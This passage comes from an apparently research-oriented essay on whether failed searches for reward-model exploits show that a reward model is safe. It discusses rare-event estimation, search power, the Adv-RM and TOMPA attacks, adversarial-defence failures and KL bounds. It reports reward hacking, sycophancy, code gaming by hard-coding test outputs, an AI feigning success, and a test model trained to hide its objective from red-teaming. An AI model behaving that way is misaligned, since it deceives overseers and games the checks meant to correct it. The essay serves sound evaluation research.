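|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal curve fitted to margins | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
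| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, interacting tokens | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, though its best average loss was close to that of an estimator that is always about ten times too high. Fitting a normal curve was barely better than guessing a constant. Like the weak baseline in the forecasting experiments, it used the whole distribution to predict the tail. A developer who fits a normal curve to the gaps between proxy and true reward could easily make the same mistake.

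Importance sampling has to find examples of the rare event, so when its search fails, the estimate is zero and the developer has only another null result. Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which turned zeros into small positive numbers. A developer with a new reward model doesn't know the true probabilities, so they couldn't make this adjustment.

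Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, objected to that adjustment and devised a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero. The loss is a proper scoring rule, which means that an estimator minimizes its expected loss by reporting its best estimate. Users can also choose how much more the loss penalizes underestimates than overestimates.

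They tested a new estimator on the same models and the same kinds of input. It uses multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. The procedure starts with a population of activations and discards those furthest from producing the target token. It copies the survivors, moves the copies at random without letting them fall below the current level, and repeats with a higher level. The estimate is the product of the shares that survive each round. If one in ten survived each of nine rounds, the estimate would be one in a billion.

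When overestimates and underestimates are penalized about equally, splitting had the lowest loss on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with recombined activations on the two-layer model. When underestimates are penalized much more, recombined activations did better than splitting because that method tends to overestimate. The importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens. A developer who would rather investigate a false alarm than miss an exploit might therefore prefer recombined activations, even though they are more biased.

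Splitting also depends on a statistical model of the activations, and Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates to that model's poor fit in the tail. Some activations that splitting reaches may not correspond to any real text. Parulekar and Liu describe the estimates as diagnostic evidence and say the method can't certify safety.

Both papers estimate the first token of a response to random input, which is very different from judging a whole answer. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to longer outputs from GPT-2 Small and a Gemma-2 model with about 2.6 billion parameters. They altered a copy of each model's weights to make the rare event more common, then sampled from the copy and reweighted the results. For events that depended on particular tokens appearing and were rarer than one in ten million,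 this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as random sampling, including the computation needed to prepare the copy.

Their warning about "under-coverage" applies to reward models too. If the altered copy produces one kind of exploit often and another rarely, most runs will miss the second kind and the estimate will usually be too low. The developer might not suspect a problem, because the samples would still contain plenty of exploits.

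### How close anyone has come to doing this for rewards

Nobody appears to have published a test of extreme-value extrapolation or multilevel splitting on exploits of a learned reward model. EleutherAI, a research group, has used importance sampling to try to detect exploits of reward functions during training while they are still rare. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of the policy on exploits, had it write reasoning, and gave that reasoning to the original policy as the start of a response. Early in training, the method underestimated the absolute exploit rate by orders of magnitude. It also starts from known exploits, so it isn't designed to discover new kinds.

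Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) used a simpler method in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*. Their reward model was a language model that compared answers to mathematics problems with reference answers. An exploit occurs when the policy writes a worthless response, such as a lone bracket, and the reward model accepts it. Each event can be common enough to measure even when the two rarely occur together. They sampled the policy to measure how often it wrote each of 14 known kinds of worthless response, tested how often the reward model accepted them, and multiplied the two rates.

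The policy learned to exploit the reward model in 12 of 36 main training runs. In all 12, the first exploit to take hold had the highest product of the two rates. The acceptance rate alone identified that exploit in only six runs, so a developer who knows about several possible exploits should look at both rates.

This is weaker evidence about what happens after a search finds no exploits. The original policy wrote the 14 kinds of response only 19 times in 174,760 attempts, so Lyu and colleagues first trained it to write them more often. In the main runs, every exploit that took hold had started in at least 0.75% of responses, so 10,000 random samples would have contained about 75 or more examples of each. Three control runs without this preparation showed no exploitation within 300 training steps, but longer runs might have.

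### Exploits with no near misses

All of these estimates, like the upper bound from random samples, hold only for a fixed distribution, and training changes the distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and later queries come from the same source, and the other methods estimate probabilities for a model that doesn't change.

Extrapolation also requires the rare cases to continue a pattern visible in the less rare ones. Suppose that, in the invented example, one prompt in 100,000 contains an unusual phrase, and the starting policy answers half of those prompts with an exploit. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of containing none of them. The forecast at one in a million would then still be 6.5%, when the true figure would be at least 50%. The error would not be visible in the fit, because the other prompts would still follow a straight line closely.

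Such breaks are plausible for reward models. Lyu and colleagues found that the acceptance rate of a worthless string could differ by up to 67 percentage points from the average for strings of the same kind. A response that closely resembles an exploit may therefore get a low score, and a developer who looked only at that response would see no reason for concern.

Methods that move step by step towards a rare event also have trouble finding isolated cases. Yang and colleagues tried a method by Dorman and colleagues that explores outputs through small local changes, and it found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000. They attribute this to the difficulty of reaching clusters of outputs that are cut off from the rest. Wu and Hilton give an extreme theoretical case, in which a model turns its input into a scrambled code called a cryptographic hash. No feasible search could find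 an input that produces a chosen code, because getting most of the code right gives no clue about how to get the rest. The probability of that code is still easy to estimate by treating the codes as random, but this relies on understanding how the hash works, and nobody understands a learned reward model that well.

Near misses are more useful as a warning than as reassurance. Ten prompts with steadily rising exploit probabilities would give the developer a good reason to delay training, even if no sample contained an exploit. Finding no near misses makes exploits that resemble them less likely, but there could still be an isolated cluster of exploits that produced no near misses.

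## How much does a failed directed search show?

Suppose the developer in the running example goes beyond the 10,000 random samples and, before the training run, also trains an attacking policy to write bad responses that the reward model scores highly. The judge checks the policy's best attempts and finds no exploits.

This null result may be much stronger evidence than the random samples, because the attacking policy can learn to write responses that the starting policy would almost never produce. But it may be almost no evidence if the attack could not have found the exploits this reward model has.

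### Search power and false alarms

If exploits of a stated kind exist, the search reports one with probability $q_1$, its search power. If none exist, it still reports one with probability $q_0$, its false-alarm rate, for instance because the judge mistakes a clumsy but correct answer for an exploit. The likelihood ratio of a null result is

$$\Lambda = \frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}$$

This has the same form as the ratio for random samples, except that Kaur replaces the two exploit rates with $q_1$ and $q_0$ so that the analysis covers any search method.

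Suppose that before the search, the developer believed exploits exist with probability 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. The search has a power of 0.9, meaning it would succeed nine times in ten if exploits exist, and a false-alarm rate of 0.1. If the search fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, and the odds drop to 1 to 1. So the developer should still put the probability of exploits at 50%.

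The same search might find a subtler kind of exploit, such as a fluent proof with one false step in the middle, only one time in five. If the developer was again 90% sure beforehand, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.9 and the probability falls to about 89%. The failed search is therefore nearly useless as evidence about this kind of exploit, though it was fairly informative about the previous one.

| Probability of exploits before the search | After a null result, power 0.9 | After a null result, power 0.5 | After a null result, power 0.2 |
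|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 36% | 47% |
| 90% | 50% | 83% | 89% |
| 99% | 92% | 98% | 99% |

Kaur chose the values 0.9 and 0.1 as an illustration and did not measure them, but they show why directed search is attractive. One failed campaign with those values provides 3.17 bits of evidence. A fixed set of test prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide as much, if the question were whether the harm rate is one in 1,000 or half that.

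A high false-alarm rate also weakens a null result. Suppose the search has a power of 0.9 but reports an exploit 85% of the time even when there are none. The chance of a null result is then 10% if exploits exist and 15% if they don't, so a null result lowers the developer's credence that exploits exist only from 90% to 86%. Kaur points out that an attack's success rate, the figure researchers usually publish, can't distinguish this search from the better one.

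The false-alarm rate is hard to measure because the developer can't get a reward model that is certain to have no exploits. Kaur notes that an upper limit on the rate is enough for a cautious estimate. The developer can also lower the rate by having people check every response that the judge flags. At a rate of zero, the 50% in the example would become 47%, so once false alarms are fairly rare, how much a failed search shows depends almost entirely on search power.

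The prior of 90% matters just as much. Bukharin and colleagues attacked three large public reward models and found exploits in all three, and Zhang and colleagues found them in both of the models they attacked. A prior of 90% therefore looks low for the broad claim that a new reward model has some exploit. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) add 26 anecdotes about AI systems that surprised their makers, including one that sought out drug-induced hallucinations in a video game to feign success. They picked the anecdotes, though, so the collection can't show how often such surprises happen. There is much less evidence on narrower claims, such as that the reward model has exploits an expert reader would miss.

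How far the probability of exploits has to fall depends on how bad a mistake would be. Under Kaur's decision rule, a developer who thinks training on an exploitable reward model is ten times as bad as an unnecessary delay should go ahead only if the odds of exploits are 1 to 10 or lower. If the odds start at 9 to 1, reaching that threshold takes a likelihood ratio of 1/90. Even with no false alarms, a single failed search would need a power of nearly 99% to provide that ratio.

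### A whole campaign is one trial

The developer could also search again. If the misses are independent, two failed searches of the better kind would lower the developer's estimate from 90% to 10%, and three would lower it to about 1%. But the developer can easily overestimate how many of the searches were independent.

In a directed search, each attempt depends on the results of earlier ones. Kaur therefore counts a hundred probes by one expert, each chosen in light of the last, as a single trial. A million responses written by an attacking policy during training also count as one trial. A second trial must use a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over from the first. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the formula in their own favour by counting each probe as a trial.

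Real replications take a lot of compute. Bukharin and colleagues needed about 12 hours on 16 GPUs to train one attacker with their method, Adv-RM. An ordinary policy training run took them just as long, so ten replications of the attack would take as much compute as ten training runs.

Their results also suggest that the many exploits found in one search may amount to only a few distinct ones. When they added Adv-RM's exploits to a reward model's training data, about 1,000 examples worked best, and adding more made the final policy worse. They suspect the examples were too similar.

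Starting again with a new seed guards against bad luck, but it doesn't help if the method can't find a certain kind of exploit. To see this, let $w_k$ be the probability that the exploits, if there are any, are of kind $k$, and let $q_k$ be the search's power against that kind. After $n$ failed campaigns the likelihood ratio is

$$\Lambda_n = \sum_k w_k \left(\frac{1-q_k}{1-q_0}\right)^n$$

Suppose there are nine equally likely kinds of exploit. The search always finds eight of them, but for the ninth it reports an exploit only as often as it would for a clean reward model. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1, its average power is still 0.9. The likelihood ratio is one ninth whether one campaign has failed or a hundred have. The first failure rules out the eight easy kinds, and later failures provide no evidence about the ninth, so the developer's probability that the reward model has an exploit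 stays at 50%.

A different method could do better even if it is weaker overall. If it had a power of 0.5 against the ninth kind and the same false-alarm rate, one failed campaign would lower the developer's estimate from 50% to 36%.

Searches that look different can still miss the same exploits. They may, for example, use the same judge, train their attackers from the same language model, or rank their attempts with reward models trained on the same human comparisons. A developer should list what the searches have in common before multiplying their likelihood ratios.

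### Measuring power with planted exploits

A failed search alone doesn't show how likely the search was to find an exploit if one existed. To measure that likelihood, the developer needs to run the search on a positive control, a reward model with known exploits. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build such reference models when they test for dangerous capabilities, but almost none publish how often their tests detect the capability. Without that figure, readers can't tell how strong the evidence from a null result is.

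For a reward model, the developer might relabel some of the training comparisons so that responses with a chosen flaw always win, then check that the trained reward model scores such responses too highly. Searchers who don't know what the flaw is would then run their usual search, with the usual judge. Without the judge, the test would measure only whether the search reaches exploits, but search power also depends on whether the judge recognises them.

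The developer needs many such controls. If the searchers find the flaw in 18 out of 20 reward models, the best estimate of their power is 0.9, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.68 to 0.99. If their power were 0.68, the developer's probability of exploits after a null result would be 76% instead of 50%.

Planted exploits may also make a search look more powerful than it is. The developer can plant only exploits that somebody has thought of, and a judge is more likely to recognise a familiar flaw. Relabelling also tends to produce crude flaws. If the reward model over-rewards the same feature on every prompt, training consistently pushes an attacking policy towards it, whereas a natural exploit may work only on unusual prompts.

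Natural exploits from older reward models aren't crude in this way, but an earlier search found them, so they too are probably easier to find than average. A planted password of random characters would be harder to find than most natural exploits, so testing with one could underestimate the search.

A search can also lose power when the model is trained to resist it. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt an Anthropic test model that exploits known reward model biases. Their automated red-teaming pipeline readily got the model to reveal this objective. After they trained the model against that pipeline, it almost never confessed in 100 new runs, although it exploited the biases as much as before.

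That model was a language model trained to hide something. A frozen reward model, by contrast, gives a text the same score whoever submits it, so it can't behave differently when tested. But developers often retrain a reward model on the exploits a search finds. If they measured the search's power on the original model, that measurement may not apply to the retrained one.

### Adv-RM before and after retraining

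Adv-RM relies on disagreement between two reward models, the target $R_1$ and a second model $R_2$, with scores rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Bukharin and colleagues train an attacking policy by reinforcement learning to maximise

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

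The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score the target gives the starting policy's responses to the prompt. The weight $\lambda$ was between 8 and 12 in the experiments. The constant $C$ ensures that a response scoring below the threshold always gets a lower reward than one scoring above it.

This objective uses the second reward model to identify bad responses, which would work poorly on ordinary responses. Among the starting policy's responses, the gap between the two models' scores had almost no correlation with true reward (−0.05). Among the attacking policy's responses, the correlation was −0.70, so a large gap was a fairly good sign that a response was bad.

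They first tested the attack in a synthetic setting, where a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true reward and the target was a smaller reward model trained on the larger model's labels. With four attempts at each prompt, Adv-RM succeeded on all 128 test prompts by the stricter of their two criteria. The synonym and style attacks had failed on every prompt by that criterion. Ordinary training against the same target, continued for three times the best number of steps, led to exploits on only 1.3% of prompts.

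Small changes to the attack greatly changed its success rate. The full version succeeded 93% of the time on its training prompts. The rate was 73% without a final step that discards weak attempts, 16% with equal weights on the two reward models, and 0% without the threshold.

Suppose, for example, that $\lambda$ is 10 and the threshold is 0. A response that scores 1 with the target and −3 with the second model earns 31, and it is probably an exploit. A response that scores −2 and −5 would earn 48 without the threshold, so the attacking policy would prefer it. But the target already gives that response a low score, so it isn't an exploit. A team that forgot the threshold would have reported a null result for a reward model that had exploits on every test prompt.

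The 100% is the share of prompts on which one Adv-RM campaign succeeded, not Adv-RM's search power. Counted by campaign, Adv-RM found exploits in all four reward models, including the three public ones. Four successes in four trials are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a power as low as 47%. At that power, and with a false-alarm rate of 0.1, a null result would lower the developer's probability that exploits exist only from 90% to 84%.

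For the three public reward models, which had no gold score, the table gives the share of pairs in which each judge preferred the response that the target had scored lower:

| Target and attack | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B, synonyms | 20% | 56% | 2% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B, synonyms | 13% | 27% | 1% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B, Adv-RM | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B, Adv-RM | 79% | 76% | 82% |

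The Llama judge confirmed far fewer of Adv-RM's attacks on Llama-Nemotron 70B than people did, while DeepSeek-R1 flagged the synonym attacks far more often than people did. Those flags may be false alarms, or the annotators, who could rate two responses equally good, may have let small flaws pass. Each human figure is based on only about 50 pairs, so it could easily be off by ten percentage points.

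A judge that misses most exploits can still be good enough for a search if its misses are independent of each other. If it had a 24% chance of recognising each one, it would almost certainly flag at least one of 50 exploits. A greater danger is a kind of exploit that the judge misses every time, because producing more examples would not help the judge catch it.

Adv-RM stopped working after two rounds of retraining. Its four earlier successes are weak evidence of its power at that point, because retraining first removes the exploits it finds easily and leaves any that are harder for it to find. If its power against these harder exploits were 0.2, the developer's probability would fall only from 90% to 89%.

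The two- to threefold gain in stable training steps is better evidence that the retraining helped, because it didn't depend on the attack, though it did rely on two language models and another reward model as judges. In the synthetic setting, the best policy improved only slightly, and most of the benefit was that training took longer to go wrong.

### Another team tries the same defence

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, included Adv-RM's retraining method among the defences that they compared with their own. They measured two failures. One was sycophancy, here the tendency to give up a correct answer when the user disagrees. The other was code gaming, such as hard-coding the outputs that visible tests expect instead of solving the problem. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were:

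| Failure | Before reinforcement learning | After, with no defence | After, with the Adv-RM defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 47.6% |
| Code gaming | 3.8% | 56.9% | 36.4% |

The defence prevented about 60% of the rise in sycophancy and 39% of the rise in code gaming. Results were similar with two other language models. Beigi and colleagues argue that disagreement between reward models can't expose these exploits because both models learned the same biases from their training data. Bukharin and colleagues had acknowledged this limitation.

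This looks like a case of a reward model that passed its search and then failed in training, but the paper doesn't establish that. It describes the Adv-RM defence in a single line and doesn't report how many rounds of retraining the team ran, or whether they continued until Adv-RM's own attack failed. The figures show that retraining on the exploits Adv-RM finds can leave many exploits in place, but not how often this happens once Adv-RM can no longer attack the reward model successfully. Beigi and colleagues were also promoting a rival defence, so they had less reason to make Adv-RM work as well as it could.

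They also retrained a reward model on exploits that their own attacker had found. Sycophancy then reached 43.1% and code gaming 32.3%, slightly lower than with Adv-RM's examples but still far above the starting rates. Their attacker had evidently found some exploits that Adv-RM missed, but it had missed many others.

Their experiments suggest that an attack can produce kinds of exploit it wasn't aimed at. When an attacker was trained only on code gaming, its rate of sycophancy also rose, from 36% to 59%. Recognising an unfamiliar kind of exploit was harder. The team trained detectors to tell exploits from good responses, and measured how often they ranked a random good response above a random exploit, where guessing gives 50%. Detectors trained on sycophancy or on overlong answers scored 75% to 77% on the other kind. Scores on an unfamiliar kind were only 55% to 62% when either the training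 or the test involved code gaming. A developer whose judge has learned from old exploits could therefore run a search that produces a new kind and still report a null result.

### Random strings against learned attacks

The comparison by Zhang and colleagues shows unusually clearly that the search made the difference. None of the 800 random strings, eight for each of 100 prompts, beat GPT-5's answer, while the two versions of their learned attack, TOMPA, beat it 97.6% and 100% of the time. The winning responses were all gibberish, so recognizing them as exploits didn't require a sophisticated judge.

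If the 800 random strings count as independent, finding no exploits among them puts the rate of such exploits among random strings below 0.4%, by the rule of three. That may well be true, but it isn't evidence about what an attacker can find.

The random strings' scores also gave no sign that learned responses could score higher than GPT-5's answers. GPT-5's answers averaged 17.5 points, and the best of the eight random strings for each prompt averaged −2.3. The learned responses averaged 33.6 in one version and 43.8 in the other. A second reward model gave similar results, except that 1% of random strings beat the reference answers.

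Even TOMPA might have failed with slightly different settings. In one version of the attack, the team cut the finished responses short and scored what was left. The average score was about 7 at 1,792 tokens, well below GPT-5's, and above 30 at the full 2,048 tokens. A developer who had capped responses at 1,792 tokens would have missed these particular exploits, although an attacker trained under that cap might have found others. Zhang and colleagues also gave their attackers no KL penalty, so their results don't show whether an ordinary training run would ever reach such gibberish.

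### Defences that passed their first tests

Attacks on reward models are too recent to show how often a finding of no exploits survives a second, harder search, but research on image classifiers has a longer record. It studies adversarial examples, which are images changed so slightly that people hardly notice, yet a classifier labels them wrongly. Researchers who propose a defence usually attack it themselves and report that the attacks mostly fail, which is close to a null result from a directed search.

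*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine such defences from a single conference. All nine claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier, and none offered a mathematical proof. The paper's attacks broke six completely and one partly, within the limits the original papers had set for attackers. Those seven defences had deprived the usual searches of useful gradients, so the searches failed even though adversarial examples still existed.

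Athalye and colleagues list signs that a search failed because the search itself was weak. One is that random sampling finds adversarial examples where the directed search finds none. Another is that the search sometimes fails even when the attacker may change the image as much as they like. A developer could adapt the second check to reward models by letting the attacking policy write anything, including gibberish. If the search still can't raise the score of a bad response, Zhang and colleagues' results make a broken search a more likely explanation than a sound reward model.

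Testing improved after that. About a third of new defences in 2018 came with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the specific defence being tested, and by 2020 nearly all did. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, nevertheless got past all thirteen recent defences they examined. They needed no new techniques, but they had to study each defence closely, and no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen. A common mistake in the original tests was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence. A developer who runs a published attack on reward models unchanged makes the same mistake.

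The same pattern appeared with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported bypassing 12 defences against malicious prompts, most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The team also held a contest with more than 500 people, who succeeded in every scenario they faced, while a fixed set of older attacks succeeded in none.

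Published cases may over-represent broken defences, which is a fair objection to using the 2020 and 2025 results as failure rates. A paper about thirteen defences that all held up would be harder to publish, and attackers have reason to pick targets that look weak. Neither group of defences is a random sample, because Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrated different ideas and Nasr and colleagues wanted to cover a range of techniques. However, Tramèr and colleagues state that they reported on every defence they initially selected, whatever the outcome.

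The objection applies less to the 2018 study, which covered every defence at the conference that met a fixed rule. Seven of the nine (78%) failed at least partly. This is the share of clean results that turned out to be wrong, so it corresponds to the developer's probability that exploits exist after a search finds none. With only nine cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from 40% to 97%. The comparison with reward models is also loose. Exploits are probably easier to find in reward models, because a search can try any text, while attackers of image classifiers are allowed only tiny changes.

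One of the two defences that survived in 2018 was adversarial training, which trains a classifier on the examples that fool it, much as Bukharin and colleagues retrained their reward models. Its inventors had checked for all the warning signs on Athalye and colleagues' list, and their claims held up against the new attacks. Those claims were modest, since the classifier labelled only 47% of images correctly under attack. Athalye and colleagues also caution that training on one type of image change gives only limited protection against others.

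## How does the pressure of a search compare with that of training?

The 10,000 random samples in the running example are a small search compared with the training run that follows. If the starting policy produces a certain exploit once in 100,000 responses, the search misses it with probability 90.5%. A training run of a million responses would contain about ten examples of the same exploit, and the chance that it contains at least one is

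$$1-(1-10^{-5})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 99.995\%$$

This would be true even if training never changed the policy.

Small research runs also produce more responses than the developer's search. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies to write stories, using 192 prompts per step and two responses to each. Over about 460 steps, they generated roughly 177,000 responses, or 18 times as many as the search. A run of that size has an 83% chance of producing the one-in-100,000 exploit at least once. Zhang and colleagues used 512 responses per step to train their attackers, so the developer's whole search would equal about 20 of those steps.

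### From one example to many

Once an exploit turns up in training, the algorithm makes it more frequent. Zhang and colleagues used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common method in which the policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt. The algorithm then compares each score $R_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

The update raises the probability of a response's tokens when its $A_i$ is positive and lowers it when $A_i$ is negative. If seven of eight responses score 0 and the eighth is an exploit that scores 5, the exploit gets an $A_i$ of 2.6 and the others get −0.4. These values would not change if the exploit scored 0.5 or 50, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. No response in a group of eight can get more than 2.6, so even a slightly overrated exploit can have the largest possible effect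 if the other scores are equal. GRPO does limit how much a single update can gain from changing a token's probability.

Suppose, for illustration, that each appearance of the exploit doubles its probability. With 512 responses per step, an exploit with a rate of one in 100,000 first appears after about 195 steps on average. The next appearance takes about 98 more steps, the one after that 49, and so on, so the exploit becomes common after about 390 steps, half of which pass before it first appears. In real training, updates on other responses may lower the exploit's probability in the meantime.

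The KL penalty affects how likely an exploit becomes by the end of training, because the best policy under it weights each response by $\exp(R/\beta)$. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the exploit scores 1.15 points more than every other response, its probability rises from one in 100,000 to about one in two. If $\beta$ is 0.2, it rises to only 0.3%. To predict whether the penalty will contain an exploit, a developer therefore needs to know how far the exploit outscores ordinary responses, which is hard to measure for an exploit nobody has found.

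Reinforcement learning seems to work mainly with what the starting policy can already write. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team compared language models before and after reinforcement learning on math problems. At more than 83% of token positions, next-token probabilities were nearly identical before and after training, even without a KL penalty. At the other positions, training mostly moved probability between tokens that were already plausible. The rewards came from checking final answers, so the pattern might differ with a learned reward model.

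A response can be extremely rare without containing any rare token. If an exploit depends on ten choices, and the starting policy makes each one time in ten, the exploit's probability is one in ten billion, so 10,000 samples will almost certainly miss it. Training could still reach it if each choice raises the score a little by itself, because each could then become common separately.

### A limit on the trained policy's exploit rate

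The null result does imply something about the trained policy if the developer knows how far training moved it. With $p$ still the exploit rate under the starting policy, let $q$ be the rate under the trained policy and $D$ the KL divergence between the two. Now sort all responses into two groups, exploits and everything else, and compare only the probabilities that the two policies give to each group. Merging outcomes like this can never increase the KL divergence (statisticians call this the data processing inequality), so

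$$q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p} \;\le\; D$$

The developer found no exploits in 10,000 samples, so $p$ is at most 0.0003, with 95% confidence. At a distance of 1 nat, the largest $q$ that satisfies the inequality is about 18%. The first term is then $0.18\times\ln 600$, or 1.15, and the second is −0.16, so they sum to about 1. The table gives the largest possible exploit rate at other distances, and what it would be if the developer had found no exploits in ten million samples.

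| KL divergence from the starting policy | Highest exploit rate after 10,000 clean samples | Highest exploit rate after 10 million clean samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 0.03% | 0.00003% |
| 0.01 nats | 0.5% | 0.13% |
| 0.1 nats | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| 1 nat | 18% | 9% |
| 5 nats | 69% | 38% |
| 10 nats | no limit | 71% |

After $n$ clean samples, the inequality sets no limit on the exploit rate beyond $\ln(n/3)$ nats, which is 8.1 nats for the developer's search. Larger samples help little because the inequality depends on the sample size only through its logarithm. A thousand times as many clean samples would halve the highest possible exploit rate at 1 nat and extend the range where the limit applies from 8.1 to 15.0 nats.

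These figures are upper limits, not forecasts. Training would reach them only if it used its entire KL divergence to make exploits more common, without changing the relative probabilities of any other responses. Ordinary training also changes tone, length and accuracy, and these changes use up some of $D$. But the samples alone cannot justify a lower limit, because a reward model that gave every exploit the same high score and every other response the same low score would produce this worst case.

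The calculation assumes that the search and the training run draw prompts from the same distribution. It also takes $D$ as an average over those prompts, and the value for a single prompt can be much higher. An average of 0.1 nats could mean 10 nats on one prompt in 100 and zero on the rest. Nearly every response to those few prompts could then be an exploit, even though the overall rate would stay below 2.8%.

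A weak judge raises the highest possible rate at 1 nat only slightly. If the judge recognises only 30% of exploits, the upper bound on $p$ more than triples, but the highest possible rate rises from 18% to 22%.

### How far training runs move

Whether this helps depends on how far real training runs move the policy. *Closing the Loop* (2026) reports the KL divergence for small research runs on looped language models, which pass their input through the same layers several times. In a successful run on school mathematics problems, it grew from 0.013 to 0.084. In a run on harder problems, it reached only 0.003, and the policy stayed close to where it started. Four more runs with a lower learning rate ended near 0.0002.

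If these figures measure the divergence of whole responses, the developer's null result is still quite informative. At 0.084 nats, exploits could make up at most about 2.5% of responses. But training software often records an average per token, and the divergence of a whole response is the sum over its tokens. At 0.084 nats per token, a 100-token response would have a divergence of 8.4 nats, and the null result would not rule out any rate of exploits. Using the inequality therefore requires knowing which quantity the software reports.

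*Closing the Loop* treats persistently tiny KL values as a sign that a run is unlikely to improve the model. So if a run stays close enough to the starting policy for the null result to mean much, the policy may not be learning much.

There is little other public evidence. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) tracks the divergence of whole responses while training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics. It describes this as a low-KL setting and suggests that long runs like those used to train reasoning models may produce much larger divergences. No developer of a leading model appears to have published comparable figures for its production runs.

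### Matching a trained policy by sampling

A developer can apply optimization pressure without training anything. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the starting policy writes $n$ responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Repeating this defines a new policy, whose KL divergence from the starting policy is at most

$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This is 5.9 nats for a thousand samples, 8.2 for 10,000 and 12.8 for a million.

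Researchers long treated the formula as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. In their example, a model has two equally likely outputs. Choosing the better one can at most double its probability, so the divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, however many samples one draws. The formula is accurate when the same response almost never comes up twice in $n$ draws. For a million draws, every response must have a probability far below one in a trillion, which is realistic for long answers but not for short ones such as "about ten minutes".

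By this measure, the developer's random samples applied no pressure. The developer drew only one response to each prompt, so there was nothing to choose from, and best-of-1 has a divergence of zero. The developer could instead have split the 10,000 samples into 1,000 responses to each of ten prompts, which would have given up to 5.9 nats on each. That search would be much better at finding responses that training might favour, but it would miss exploits that occur only on other prompts. The judge would also need to read only the highest-scoring response to each prompt, which would be the exploit if one outscored everything else.

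The number of draws needed to match training by sampling grows exponentially with the distance the trained policy has moved from the starting policy. When it has moved $D$ nats, a typical response from the trained policy is about $e^D$ times as probable under that policy as under the starting policy, so the starting policy needs about $e^D$ draws to produce a comparable response. That is about 150 draws per prompt at 5 nats, 22,000 at 10 nats, and nearly 500 million at 20 nats.

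In a closely related result, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that approximately $e^D$ samples from one distribution are necessary and sufficient, in a fairly general setting, to estimate an average under another. Best-of-$n$ needs somewhat more samples to reach the same distance. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) compares a policy limited to $D$ nats with best-of-$n$ at $n=e^D$, but by the formula above, best-of-$n$ then moves at most about $D-1$ nats.

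A search that draws $e^D$ samples from the starting policy, where $D$ is the KL divergence of the trained policy from the starting one, matches most of what the trained policy does but can still miss the exploit that the developer fears. Suppose training changes the starting policy only by raising the rate of one exploit from one in a billion to one in ten. The divergence is only 1.7 nats, and $e^{1.7}$ is about six. Six draws would be enough to produce the trained policy's ordinary responses, but the developer would still need around a billion to see the exploit. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026), a paper on estimating rare events, notes that this is because KL divergence averages the logarithms of the probability ratios, so a few enormous ratios have little influence on it.

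### Equal KL, unequal pressure

The best-known measurements of what happens as pressure rises are those of Gao and colleagues in 2022. Their gold reward model had 6 billion parameters, and the smaller reward models they trained on its labels had between 3 million and 3 billion. They optimised against the smaller models by best-of-$n$ and by reinforcement learning, and fitted curves to the resulting gold scores. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the curves are

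$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}}\ln d)$$

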